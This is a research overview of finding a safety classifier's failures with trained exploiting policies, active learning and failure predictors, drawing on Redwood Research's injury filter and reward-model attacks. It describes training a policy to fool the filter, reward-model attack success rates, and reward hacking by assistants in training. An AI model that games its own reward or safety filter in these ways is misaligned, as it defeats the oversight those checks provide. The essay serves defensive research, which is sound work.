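# Adversarial policies and active learning for finding classifier failures: what a trained exploiter adds to the original model

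## What are classifier failures, exploiting policies and active learning?

A classifier is a model that scores an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a record of behaviour, for some property. An email filter, for example, scores messages for spam. Developers train a classifier on labels, which are correct judgements on single inputs, usually made by people, and then use it on inputs that nobody has checked. A failure is an input on which the classifier's decision differs from the judgement its developers wanted. Good classifiers rarely fail, so their failures are hard to find. Someone who reads inputs at random may get through many thousands before finding one.

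One way to look for a classifier's failures is to train a second model, called an adversarial policy or exploiting policy, to produce inputs that the classifier scores wrongly. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model that chooses what to do or write, and this one learns by trial and error. Active learning is an older field that deals with a related problem. When there are far too many examples to label, researchers use it to choose which ones a person should label so that the classifier improves fastest.

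### The injury classifier

In August 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to build a story-writing system that never describes anyone getting hurt. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes the plan, and *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) reports the finished work. A generator, a language model that Redwood trained further on fan fiction, reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then reads all four and predicts whether a person would say that the new sentence involves an injury. If the classifier scores the sentence as safe enough, the system outputs it; otherwise the generator tries again, up to 100 times.

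Shlegeris chose the task as a small-scale version of a larger problem. There might be some behaviour that a powerful AI system must never show, and people might have a slow but trustworthy way to recognise it, such as looking carefully at each output. They would then want a fast classifier that matches those judgements and errs on the side of caution. The first goal for the injury classifier was that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of an injurious continuation. Redwood Research later wrote that the project fell well short of its aims.

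Injuries suited the purpose because contractors could recognise them without special training, while no program could supply the right answer. Under the instructions in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, an injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and the new sentence either introduced it or revealed that it was worse than the prompt suggested. Illness and death also counted. Damage to skeletons and robots did not, so the labellers had to ask about unclear cases such as vampires and the Terminator.

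An early version of the classifier accepted a story in which the narrator runs screaming across a room with a baby while a friend shouts a warning. The generator's next sentence was "I dropped my baby as I ran." In another accepted snippet, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the reader has to infer the injury from a remark about the expected effect.

Shlegeris at first did not count mistakes of this sort if the system had not grasped that anyone was hurt. In one snippet, some priests aim deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the continuation mentions obscurely that a few of them succeeded. To see whether language models understood this, he gave the whole snippet to several of them and read what they wrote next. The smaller ones, including Redwood's own generator, carried on as though nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 got it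 right. Ziegler and colleagues instead counted any injurious continuation that the classifier accepts as a failure. Their definition is easier to apply because it requires only a label, not a theory of what a model understands.

A classifier can fail by accepting a bad output or by rejecting a good one. Which error is called a false positive and which a false negative depends on what the classifier detects. Redwood's classifier detected injuries, so accepting a bad output meant missing an injury, which is a false negative. If a classifier instead detects success in a robot's task, accepting a botched attempt is a false positive.

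A filter's most serious errors are the bad outputs it accepts. If the classifier rejects a harmless sentence, the generator writes another and the reader never notices, but if it accepts an injurious one, no later step catches the mistake. Ziegler and colleagues found that their classifiers could reject around a quarter of harmless text with little loss of quality. Raters still preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

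The threshold is the score at which the decision changes from reject to accept. If $c(x,y)$ is the classifier's score for injury, given a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$, the filter accepts $y$ when

$$c(x,y) < \tau$$

and rejects it otherwise. Lowering $\tau$ lets fewer injuries through and throws away more harmless text. It teaches the classifier nothing; it only trades one kind of error for the other. Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the preference rate stayed above 48% with statistical confidence, and ended up between 0.17% and 0.21%. An injurious sentence with a score of 1% would therefore have been a failure at the 5% threshold they used while collecting difficult examples, but a correct rejection at the final one.

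These percentages are classifier scores, not actual probabilities of injury. Shlegeris warned that an earlier classifier was badly calibrated, so a score of 10% corresponded to a much lower chance that someone got hurt.

### Reward models and robots

A reward model scores how good an output is. Developers use reward models to train language models, and they count as classifiers here because their scores, too, stand in for a person's judgement. *RewardBench 2* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. A person or an automated judge compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. From many such pairs the reward model learns to give a single number to any prompt and answer. Training fits the numbers to the formula

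$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so no particular score separates good answers from bad ones, and anyone who wants a threshold has to choose one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the average score of the ordinary generator's answers to each prompt as the threshold for that prompt. A failure is then an answer that scores above the threshold even though a competent judge would think it poor.

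In a third case, from robotics, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for robots to learn tasks such as putting a book on a shelf without anyone having to write a formula for success. A user supplies images of the finished task, a classifier learns to estimate the probability that a camera image shows success, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of that probability. But the robot can reach positions unlike anything in the classifier's training images, where the classifier may wrongly report success. Because the robot seeks high scores, the errors that misdirect its training are these false reports of success.

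Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect for all of these systems, but labelling them takes people's time. A generator needs only computing power to write more continuations, and a robot produces camera images whenever it moves. Redwood drew on more than 100 labellers. Its classifiers each trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, and two people labelled each of the 100,033 snippets in the main test set, with a third settling disagreements. Only 2.4% of those test snippets contained an injury, so a labeller working through random text spends nearly all their time on snippets without one. To get more injuries into the training data, Redwood's staff wrote search rules. One looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and away from food such as bread.

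Singh and colleagues' users could also label only a small fraction of the states. A typical training run collects tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, and users answered between 25 and 75 questions per run. Some labels take even longer to produce. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that a trained linguist needs nearly seven hours to mark up the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio.

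### How an exploiting policy learns

The attraction of an exploiting policy is that it needs no labels while it trains. In its simplest form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Copy the generator. The copy is the starting point for the policy, and it can already write fluent text.
2. Give the policy a prompt and sample several outputs. Bukharin and colleagues sampled four per prompt.
3. Run the classifier on each output and use the score as the reward. For the injury classifier, a lower injury score would earn a higher reward.
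4. Adjust the policy so that outputs which scored better than the others become more likely, and outputs which scored worse become less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts.

Bukharin and colleagues carried out the fourth step with an algorithm called RLOO. For $k$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - b_i)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

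where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y_i$ after prompt $x$, and $b_i$ is the average reward of the other $k-1$ outputs. An output that beats its siblings has a positive bracket, and the update raises its probability.

Developers train ordinary assistants against reward models in much the same way. They usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. A heavy penalty keeps the policy writing much as the generator did, while a light one allows text that the generator would almost never have produced. Such text is useful for finding failures but unwelcome in a product. An assistant in training can therefore become an exploiting policy without anyone intending it. This is usually called reward hacking, which means that the policy raises its score through some shortcut without improving the quality of its output.

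Nothing in the loop checks whether the classifier was right. If someone trained a policy against the injury classifier, a sentence that describes a stabbing in terms the classifier misses would get a high reward, but so would a sentence about the weather, which is much easier to write. The score cannot be used to tell the two apart, because a failure is by definition a case where the score is wrong.

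Bukharin and colleagues measured how often this matters. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences, so they could check any answer against a verdict they treated as correct. Then they trained a policy to raise a small model's score, for three times as many steps as it took to get the best answers. An attack succeeded when the small model scored one answer of a pair higher and the large model scored the other higher. Over 128 prompts, about 8% of attacks succeeded. Many of the policy's answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. When people judged attacks on three leading reward models, the success rate was between 18% and 24%.

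The 8% is probably not an upper limit. The researchers used this policy as a baseline for their own, more elaborate method and stopped it after 150 steps, so a longer run might have found more failures. Robots may also be easier to mislead, because camera images can differ from the training images in many ways. But in these tests, most of a score-seeking policy's outputs were not failures, and a person or a check other than the score had to identify the ones that were.

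### The active learning loop

Active learning supplies the missing label and aims to label as few examples as possible. In the standard version that Settles describes, the learner starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a classifier on the labelled set, then chooses one or more examples from the pool using a selection rule, a formula that ranks examples by how useful a label would be. A person labels the chosen examples, and the learner adds them to the labelled set and retrains the classifier. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially the same cycle for systems built on language models, ending when the labelling budget runs out or the classifier stops improving.

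Choosing which examples to label can make a classifier more accurate with the same number of labels. Settles describes a classifier that sorts online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. With 30 labeled posts chosen at random, it was right 73% of the time. With 30 chosen because it was least sure about them, a selection rule known as uncertainty sampling, it was right 81% of the time. This is an easy task with two balanced classes, though, and rare failures are harder to find.

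A learner that chooses examples from a pool can only select failures the pool contains. If a failure turns up once in a million continuations, a pool of 100,000 will probably contain none. The learner can instead synthesise new examples and request labels for any input it can construct, including ones that ordinary sampling would never produce.

Synthesis can produce examples that people cannot sensibly label. Settles illustrates this with a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang, in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters and contained no recognisable symbol. Pool selection became popular partly because its examples come from a real source and so make sense.

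Language models have made synthesis more practical, since they can write new examples that read like ordinary text. Xia and colleagues describe the field as moving from selecting examples in a fixed pool towards generating them on demand. Fluent text can still be hard to label. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and on about 10% of the snippets that contractors had written to fool the classifiers.

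An exploiting policy is a synthesiser of this kind that starts as a copy of the generator and then learns only from the classifier's scores. The developers already had both of these models, and Shlegeris had already noticed that any method for spotting the classifier's likely mistakes could become part of the classifier itself. It is therefore unclear what the policy can add to the two models.

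## Does an exploiting policy know anything the original model does not?

Shlegeris argued against clever searches for failures in *Redwood Research's current project*, under the heading "No free lunch for classifier mistakes". He imagined a developer choosing which snippets from a huge unlabelled stock to send to people for labelling. If the developer has a method for picking out snippets that the classifier has probably got wrong, they could also run it at deployment, when the classifier is filtering real output, and treat each hit as a further reason to reject. That would improve the filter immediately, without any new labels. Once the filter includes the method, the method no longer finds mistakes that the filter misses.

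He offered this without proof, as a rule of thumb that had repeatedly tripped him up. He exempted one method, labeling the snippets that the classifier only just accepts. He supported the rest of the argument with two examples.

### A second model and 99 rejections

A developer could use a second classifier to find snippets that it rates as dangerous and the main classifier rates as safe. People who label those snippets will probably find more failures per hour than people who label random ones. But if the second classifier has learned something the main one hasn't, the developer could benefit immediately by combining their scores in an ensemble, though doing this well takes some care. Bukharin and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates were a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses, so a filter that penalizes every disagreement between the classifiers may reject good text.

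The second example needs no other classifier. Shlegeris suggested that if the classifier rejects 99 continuations of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about the hundredth.

He gave no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Let the classifier accept 1% of injurious continuations and 90% of safe ones, and let $p$ be the share of the generator's continuations of a given prompt that are injurious. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted continuation is injurious is

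$$P(\text{injurious}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.01\,p}{0.01\,p+0.9\,(1-p)}$$

For a quiet scene where $p$ is 10%, this comes to 0.001/0.811, or about 0.12%. For a massacre scene where $p$ is 99.9%, it is 0.00999/0.01089, or about 92%. The classifier is equally accurate in both scenes, and acceptance divides the odds of an injury by 90 in each. But in the massacre the odds start at 999 to 1, so they are still about 11 to 1 after acceptance.

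The filter has no direct access to $p$, but the run of rejections is strong evidence about it. The classifier rejects any one continuation with probability $0.99p+0.1(1-p)$, so the chance of 99 rejections in a row is that probability raised to the 99th power.

| Injurious share of continuations | Chance that an accepted one is injurious | Chance of 99 straight rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.12% | below $10^{-70}$ |
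| 50% | 1.1% | below $10^{-25}$ |
| 90% | 9.1% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 99% | 52% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 34% |

So 99 rejections make the quiet scene very unlikely, even if people very rarely write stories about massacres. Shlegeris proposed having the filter count its rejections and become stricter as the count rises, which requires no new labels.

The calculation assumes that the two acceptance rates are the same for every prompt, which surely isn't true. If the prompt already mentions blood, the classifier may reject almost any continuation. If it accepts only 1% of safe continuations, the same rate as for injurious ones, then acceptance doesn't change the odds, and with $p$ at 10% an accepted continuation is injurious 10% of the time. That is far below 92% but still about 80 times the figure for the quiet scene, so the extra caution would be worth having.

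In this example, the useful evidence comes from running the classifier and the generator together many times, not from the classifier's score for the hundredth continuation. A fair test therefore compares an exploiting policy with everything a developer could compute from those two models.

### The argument in terms of information

Information theory makes the argument exact. Let $Y$ be the true labels, the judgements people would give on every possible snippet. Nobody has collected most of them, so $Y$ is uncertain. The mutual information $I(Y;A)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $A$ reduces that uncertainty. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;A\mid B)$ is the average reduction for someone who already has $B$.

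Let $C$ be the classifier, $G$ the generator, $R$ the random seeds and $\Pi$ the exploiting policy. $G$ includes the developer's existing stock of prompts.

1. The training loop takes in the classifier, the generator and the seeds, and returns the policy, so $\Pi=f(C,G,R)$. No label enters.
2. With $C$ and $G$ fixed, only the seeds can still vary. Two policies trained from the same pair of models by the same procedure differ only through their seeds.
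3. A computer draws seeds without any regard to how people judge injuries. Given $C$ and $G$, then, $R$ is independent of $Y$.
4. It follows that $P(Y\mid C,G,\Pi)=P(Y\mid C,G)$, and therefore

$$I(Y;\Pi\mid C,G)=0$$

The same goes for every snippet the policy writes and every score the classifier gives it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) analyzes the general case of models that train on model-written data. It starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase what the data reveal about their source. According to the paper, random sampling varies the outputs but adds no information about the task.

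For the usual kind of training one can even write down what the policy contains. Suppose the developer maximises the reward $r(x,y)$ minus the usual drift penalty, with weight $\beta$ and with drift measured by the standard quantity called KL divergence. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{G(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $G(y\mid x)$ is the generator's probability of writing $y$ after prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the generator's continuations of that prompt. Dividing by $G$ and taking logarithms gives

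$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{G(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The ideal policy therefore differs from the generator by the classifier's score again, shifted by one number per prompt. That number summarises how well the generator's continuations of the prompt score overall, much as the count of rejections did. Real training never quite reaches the ideal policy, but its shortfalls also come from the generator and the classifier's scores.

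The policy may still contain information that the generator lacks. Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an outside source of information for a model trained on its verdicts, and the injury classifier is such a judge. It was trained on labels that were not used to train the generator. A policy trained on the classifier's scores can pick up some of that information, but the developer already had it in the classifier.

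Three kinds of evidence would break the premise. If $S$ is anything that the developer could not have computed from the two models, the chain rule for information gives

$$I(Y;C,G,S)=I(Y;C,G)+I(Y;S\mid C,G)$$

and the last term can be positive. A human label is the plainest case. If the two models, used as well as possible, leave a 50% chance that a snippet is a failure, one reliable label supplies a full bit. If they leave an 8% chance, which was the success rate of Bukharin and colleagues' basic attack, the label supplies about 0.4 bits, and if everyone can already tell that the snippet is harmless, it supplies almost nothing. A policy that brings people better questions can therefore make their labels worth more, even though all the new information comes from the people.

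Another model can also add information if it learned from other text or other labels. Even a classifier trained on the same labels with new random seeds may add some, because training loses part of the information in a dataset and two runs may lose different parts. The derivation compares the policy with the finished classifier, so the classifier's training data can still contain information that the classifier lacks.

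The environment can also supply evidence. Singh and colleagues' robot learns by moving a real arm, so its camera images depend on physics as well as on the classifier. Those images are new data about which positions the robot can reach. They provide evidence about the labels only if something in them, or in another sensor's readings, differs between a book on the shelf and a book on the floor.

Li and colleagues describe a loop that had no such source. In their own unfinished work, they trained a language model to judge whether responses met certain criteria, which it had to infer for itself, and then repeatedly trained it on its earlier verdicts. The judge accepted fewer of the same responses in each round until it was rejecting nearly all of them, although its criticisms looked reasonable at every stage. They give no numbers, so this evidence is anecdotal.

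Much more systematic evidence comes from an older practice. Developers with few examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, often create more by interpolating between the real ones. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) tested 91 such methods against three alternatives that add no synthetic data: leaving the data alone, giving rare cases more weight, and moving the threshold. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real cases caught. The median gain over the best alternative was below 0.01.

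They also looked at how developers check that the generated examples belong to the rare class. The usual check finds each example's nearest neighbour in the data used to generate it, which is typically one of the examples it was made from. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the 91 methods passed this check. When the researchers used neighbours from data withheld from the generator, none passed on any of the three. One method, from their own group, keeps a new example only if it passes the usual check, so its error on that check was zero. The stricter check put up to 88% of its examples in the common class.

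That method, much like a policy rewarded by a classifier, optimises the test that is supposed to validate its output. The comparison has limits. The stricter check rejects any example that lies where common cases outnumber rare ones, so it also rejects genuine rare cases where the classes overlap. Interpolation is also a far cruder generator than a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

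*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares sampling from a trained generator to enlarging a photograph, which yields more pixels at the same resolution, and derives a similar bound. But even without new information, synthetic samples can improve an estimate by smoothing it, though this introduces some bias. A classifier retrained on a policy's output might benefit in the same way.

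### Cost, search and limited computation

Shlegeris himself raised the first objection, that an ensemble may be practical for the search but need far too much computing power for the filter. A developer might run a search once, over a weekend, whereas the filter has to judge every continuation. He still thought that this left the core of the problem "probably solved", because the developer can distil the ensemble by training a single model to reproduce its combined scores. Distillation takes computing power but no human labels. So limited computing power is a good reason to run a search, but it doesn't make the search a source of new knowledge about injuries.

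I find a different gap more serious.

The argument is about recognising a failure in a snippet the developer already has, but the developer must also find such snippets. Shlegeris assumed a giant stock of unlabelled snippets and asked only how to choose among them. A classifier and generator may together contain all the information needed to flag a certain kind of failure, but that doesn't help if the generator would need a million tries to write one, whereas a trained policy may need only a few. The equation $I(Y;\Pi\mid C,G)=0$ still holds, because it treats everything a developer could ever compute from the two models as already known.

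Shannon's measure of information assumes unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) set out to remove that assumption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their main example is an intercepted coded message. By Shannon's measure, it is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would decode it, but it is nearly useless to anyone with an ordinary computer.

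Their definition starts from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction methods that an observer can actually use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average penalty that any method in the family can achieve,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers the penalty:

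$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the observer sees nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, computation on $X$ can raise the result. For example, when $t$ is the decoding program and $\mathcal V$ is a set of ordinary language-processing methods, $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$ is roughly zero and $I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)$ is greater.

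Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as consistent with the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use, without adding any. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but the second description is safer for exploiting policies because it makes clear where the information came from.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form, which measures what one source adds for a given kind of predictor beyond another source. For an exploiting policy, that quantity is

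$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid C,G)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid C,G,\Pi)$$

and it can be positive when the Shannon version is zero. Training a policy takes many thousands of calls to the classifier and stores the outcome in weights that can then produce a high-scoring snippet in one pass. Someone who could not afford those calls gains something real.

Much of what an exploiting policy adds is knowledge about the classifier rather than about the correct labels. Suppose a trained policy writes many scenes in which someone falls through ice. A reader learns that the classifier gives such scenes low injury scores, which was implicit in its weights but which nobody could have read off them. The reader still has to judge whether the people in the scenes get hurt.

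### Can computation create something to learn?

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules fit on a page, but the trained network takes up megabytes. By Shannon's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they think this measure clearly fails to capture what it gained from training.

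Their measure, epiplexity, separates learnable structure from noise. Take all the programs $P$ that can model the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log 1/P(X)\big]$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the program that minimizes the sum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is their time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

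Computation can increase either time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long string, and Finzi and colleagues prove that this raises the time-bounded entropy by almost the full difference in length. It adds almost no epiplexity, so the string contains almost nothing to learn.

They then trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that update by a fixed rule. Each row had 64 cells and ran for 48 steps. Rule 15 produced simple periodic patterns, which the models learned immediately. Rule 30 produced output that looked random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept learning as they got more computing power. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can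 therefore produce something worth learning, but more computation doesn't guarantee that it will.

The AlphaZero case is less encouraging for exploiting policies than it looks, because the rules of chess correctly determine who won each game AlphaZero plays against itself. The injury classifier's verdicts can be wrong, and the search is meant to find the wrong ones. Computation can work out consequences of what the two models already contain, but no amount of training will produce a person's judgement of an odd case if that judgement doesn't follow from anything in either model.

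Epiplexity also measures structure regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A policy that had learned to fool the classifier with elaborate formatting might produce text with many regularities and hardly any injuries. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures what data would add for someone who already has a given model. This is closer to the question about exploiting policies. They leave its use for choosing training data to later work.

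Epiplexity is also awkward to measure. The quicker of the two proposed estimation methods usually gives a figure several times higher than the more rigorous one, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a follow-up, notes that neither method provides a low-compute, batch-by-batch signal that a model could train on directly. As a result, nobody can yet simply reward a policy for writing informative text.

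### The generator's concept of violence

If a policy mainly draws out what the original models already contain, it matters how much of that the filter leaves unused. Shlegeris and the writer Gwern Branwen argued about this in the comments under the 2021 post. Gwern asked whether Redwood had tried steering the generator to write only violent continuations and then sending people the ones the classifier missed. Another option was to look for a "violence latent", a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how violent the text is.

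Shlegeris replied that Redwood had tried some less sophisticated versions. He worried that training the classifier already amounts to finding that direction. If the steered generator and the classifier rely on the same concept of violence, the generator will write exactly the scenes the classifier catches, and the mistakes hardest to remove will be the ones this process can't find.

Gwern answered that control over the concept would still be valuable. A developer could hold the level of violence constant and vary everything else to collect many kinds of violent passages that random sampling would almost never produce. Even a poor version of the concept would be a better starting point than brute force. If the model had no usable concept of violence, Gwern thought it was probably too stupid to be much use for this kind of research.

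Shlegeris pointed out that the project was about injuries, which are not quite the same as violence. He expected the snippets that activate the concept most strongly to be the easy ones. He thought the classifier probably accepted the scene with the dropped baby because the model didn't really represent it as an injury, so a search for maximum injury would never find it. But he also speculated that the model might have about 20 different concepts for violence, which training had to find one by one.

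Gwern and Shlegeris were partly discussing different problems, since Gwern's case depends on reaching unusual text and Shlegeris's on recognising an injury in it. The guess about 20 concepts helps Gwern's case. If training had connected the classifier to only 17 of them, steering the generator by the other three would produce injuries that the classifier misses but the generator, in some sense, understands. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about the true number.

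Redwood's models also differed more than Shlegeris's worry suggests. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a model built for reading text, while the generators were GPT-3 and a version of GPT-Neo. The models were trained separately, so their concepts of violence may not have matched.

Shlegeris's test shows a gap of this kind. The classifier accepted the snippet about the gun, whose shot had the effect one would expect, but the generator continued the story as though someone had been hurt. The system as a whole had the relevant knowledge, but the classifier did not use it. For the snippet about Fil and the priests, the answer depends on which generator the policy starts from. Redwood's version of GPT-Neo seemed to miss the injury, as did some of the classifiers, so a policy built from those models would probably have had no knowledge of it to use. The largest GPT-3 model, which Redwood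 also used as a generator, did understand the snippet, so a policy that started from it would have had that knowledge.

By the no-free-lunch argument, a developer who knows about the gun case should improve the filter directly. The filter could have the generator continue each candidate a few times and check whether anyone is wounded. This multiplies the compute needed, and someone has to decide how many of the continuations must mention a wound, which Shlegeris said he did not know how to choose. Asking the model directly whether the text contains violence or injury takes less compute but is less dependable. Quintin Pope, commenting on Redwood Research's 2022 review of the project, reported that GPT-3 failed on one of the review's egregious examples when he asked it this question with no worked examples.

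It takes less compute to build the classifier on the generator's own internal activity. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. When they retrained only the model's final layer, the detector beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of the internal activity, matched a classifier 2% of the model's size while adding almost no computation. These detectors still need labelled training examples, but they can use much of what the generator has learned without anyone training an exploiting policy.

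Redwood's team never trained an exploiting policy because they expected future classifiers and policies to start from the same pretrained model. They reasoned that if a policy could reliably write some set of injurious snippets, a classifier with equivalent training data should have been able to learn that those snippets were injurious, though they said this prediction might be worth testing. Their argument applies only to a policy that produces such snippets reliably. A policy whose outputs are classifier failures 8% of the time doesn't need to understand anything the classifier doesn't, as long as a person sorts the outputs.

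## What can a trained search find that random sampling misses?

Even if an exploiting policy knows nothing about injuries that the original model doesn't, as the no-free-lunch argument holds, it may still reach failures much sooner than random sampling would. When a share $p$ of outputs are failures, the chance that $n$ random outputs include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and this reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, people have to check about 300,000 outputs, nearly twice the number of labelled snippets that each of Redwood's classifiers trained on. If 5% of a policy's outputs are failures, 59 will do. A rate of 5% isn't far-fetched, since Bukharin and colleagues' basic attack managed 8%.

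Those 59 outputs will contain about three failures, which may all be the same mistake. Suppose the classifier misses both falls through ice and oddly worded stabbings, and 99% of the policy's failures are falls through ice. Stabbings then make up 0.05% of its outputs, so people have to label about 6,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the policy has stopped producing stabbings altogether, labeling its outputs will never reveal that weakness, but random sampling from the original model eventually would.

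### How a search gets ahead of chance

Random sampling is no more likely to find a failure on its millionth attempt than on its first. A trained search can improve, but only if it gets useful feedback from unsuccessful attempts, such as the classifier's score. A rewrite that lowers a sentence's injury score from 40% to 10% doesn't get past the filter, but training makes similar rewrites more likely, and a few more steps may bring the score below the threshold. If the only feedback were whether an attempt found a failure, the policy couldn't start improving until it found one by chance.

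In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) knew only whether each run had ended in failure. The failures were crashes and falls rather than a classifier's mistakes, but the search problem is the same. One agent drove a car round simulated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough of its falls to learn from would have taken far longer than training the agent.

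The researchers trained a neural network on data from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed often. The network learned to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions (the shape of the track, or the body's initial pose) and from how far the agent's training had progressed. To find failures in the finished agent, the researchers drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

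Random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the predictor took 5. For falls, the medians were 110,000 and 33. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, finding a fall took a little over an hour instead of 77 hours. Replaying the starts that had caused failures during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one of the five humanoid agents, replaying found no falls because the agent had learned to handle all of those starts, though it still failed on others.

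A toy model in the paper explains why weak agents are informative. Let the chance of failure be

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of start $x$ and $h$ the clumsiness of agent $\theta$. Ranking the starts requires only $g$, and an agent that fails 100 times as often provides the examples needed to learn $g$ 100 times as fast. The method breaks down if the finished agent fails in ways its predecessors never did, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

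Developers of an injury classifier could likewise train a predictor on the mistakes of its earlier versions. They would have to pay for the labels, whereas a simulator records every crash automatically. The predictor is also limited to ranking starting conditions that random sampling would eventually draw. An exploiting policy can produce inputs that ordinary sampling would practically never reach, such as those in the hidden trap region in experiments on ReQueST, a method for choosing what people label.

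### Searches of pretrained networks and robots

Reinforcement learning suits this kind of search because it is good at exploiting weaknesses, though this is usually a problem for its users. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a newsletter post about testing robots, proposes training a second agent on the negative of the reward a robot earns for doing its job. The second agent would learn to arrange piles of objects and set conveyor speeds so that the robot drops things.

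In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) built searches of this type for networks that classify images, summarise text or generate pictures. For the image classifiers, the search chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation. It earned a reward when the classifier mislabelled the altered image, and a bigger one when the classifier was confident in its mistake.

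| Network searched | Failures found by random search | Failures found by trained search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (images) | 33 | 499 |
| ResNet (images) | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNet (images) | 13 | 109 |
| BART (summaries) | 35 | 109 |
| T5 (summaries) | 33 | 83 |
| Stable Diffusion (pictures) | 31 | 85 |

These gains are much smaller than the ones for falling humanoids, partly because the failures weren't rare. Even EfficientNet, the most accurate of the three classifiers, gets about 14% of unaltered images wrong.

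The trained search was also more concentrated. On AlexNet its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread over the combinations, was 5.69, against 6.92 for random search. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, the trained search was about as varied as one that used 52 of the 125 combinations equally, while random search used nearly all of them. Sagar and colleagues count low entropy as a merit because they take it as a sign of certainty about the failures found, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to know all of a network's weaknesses.

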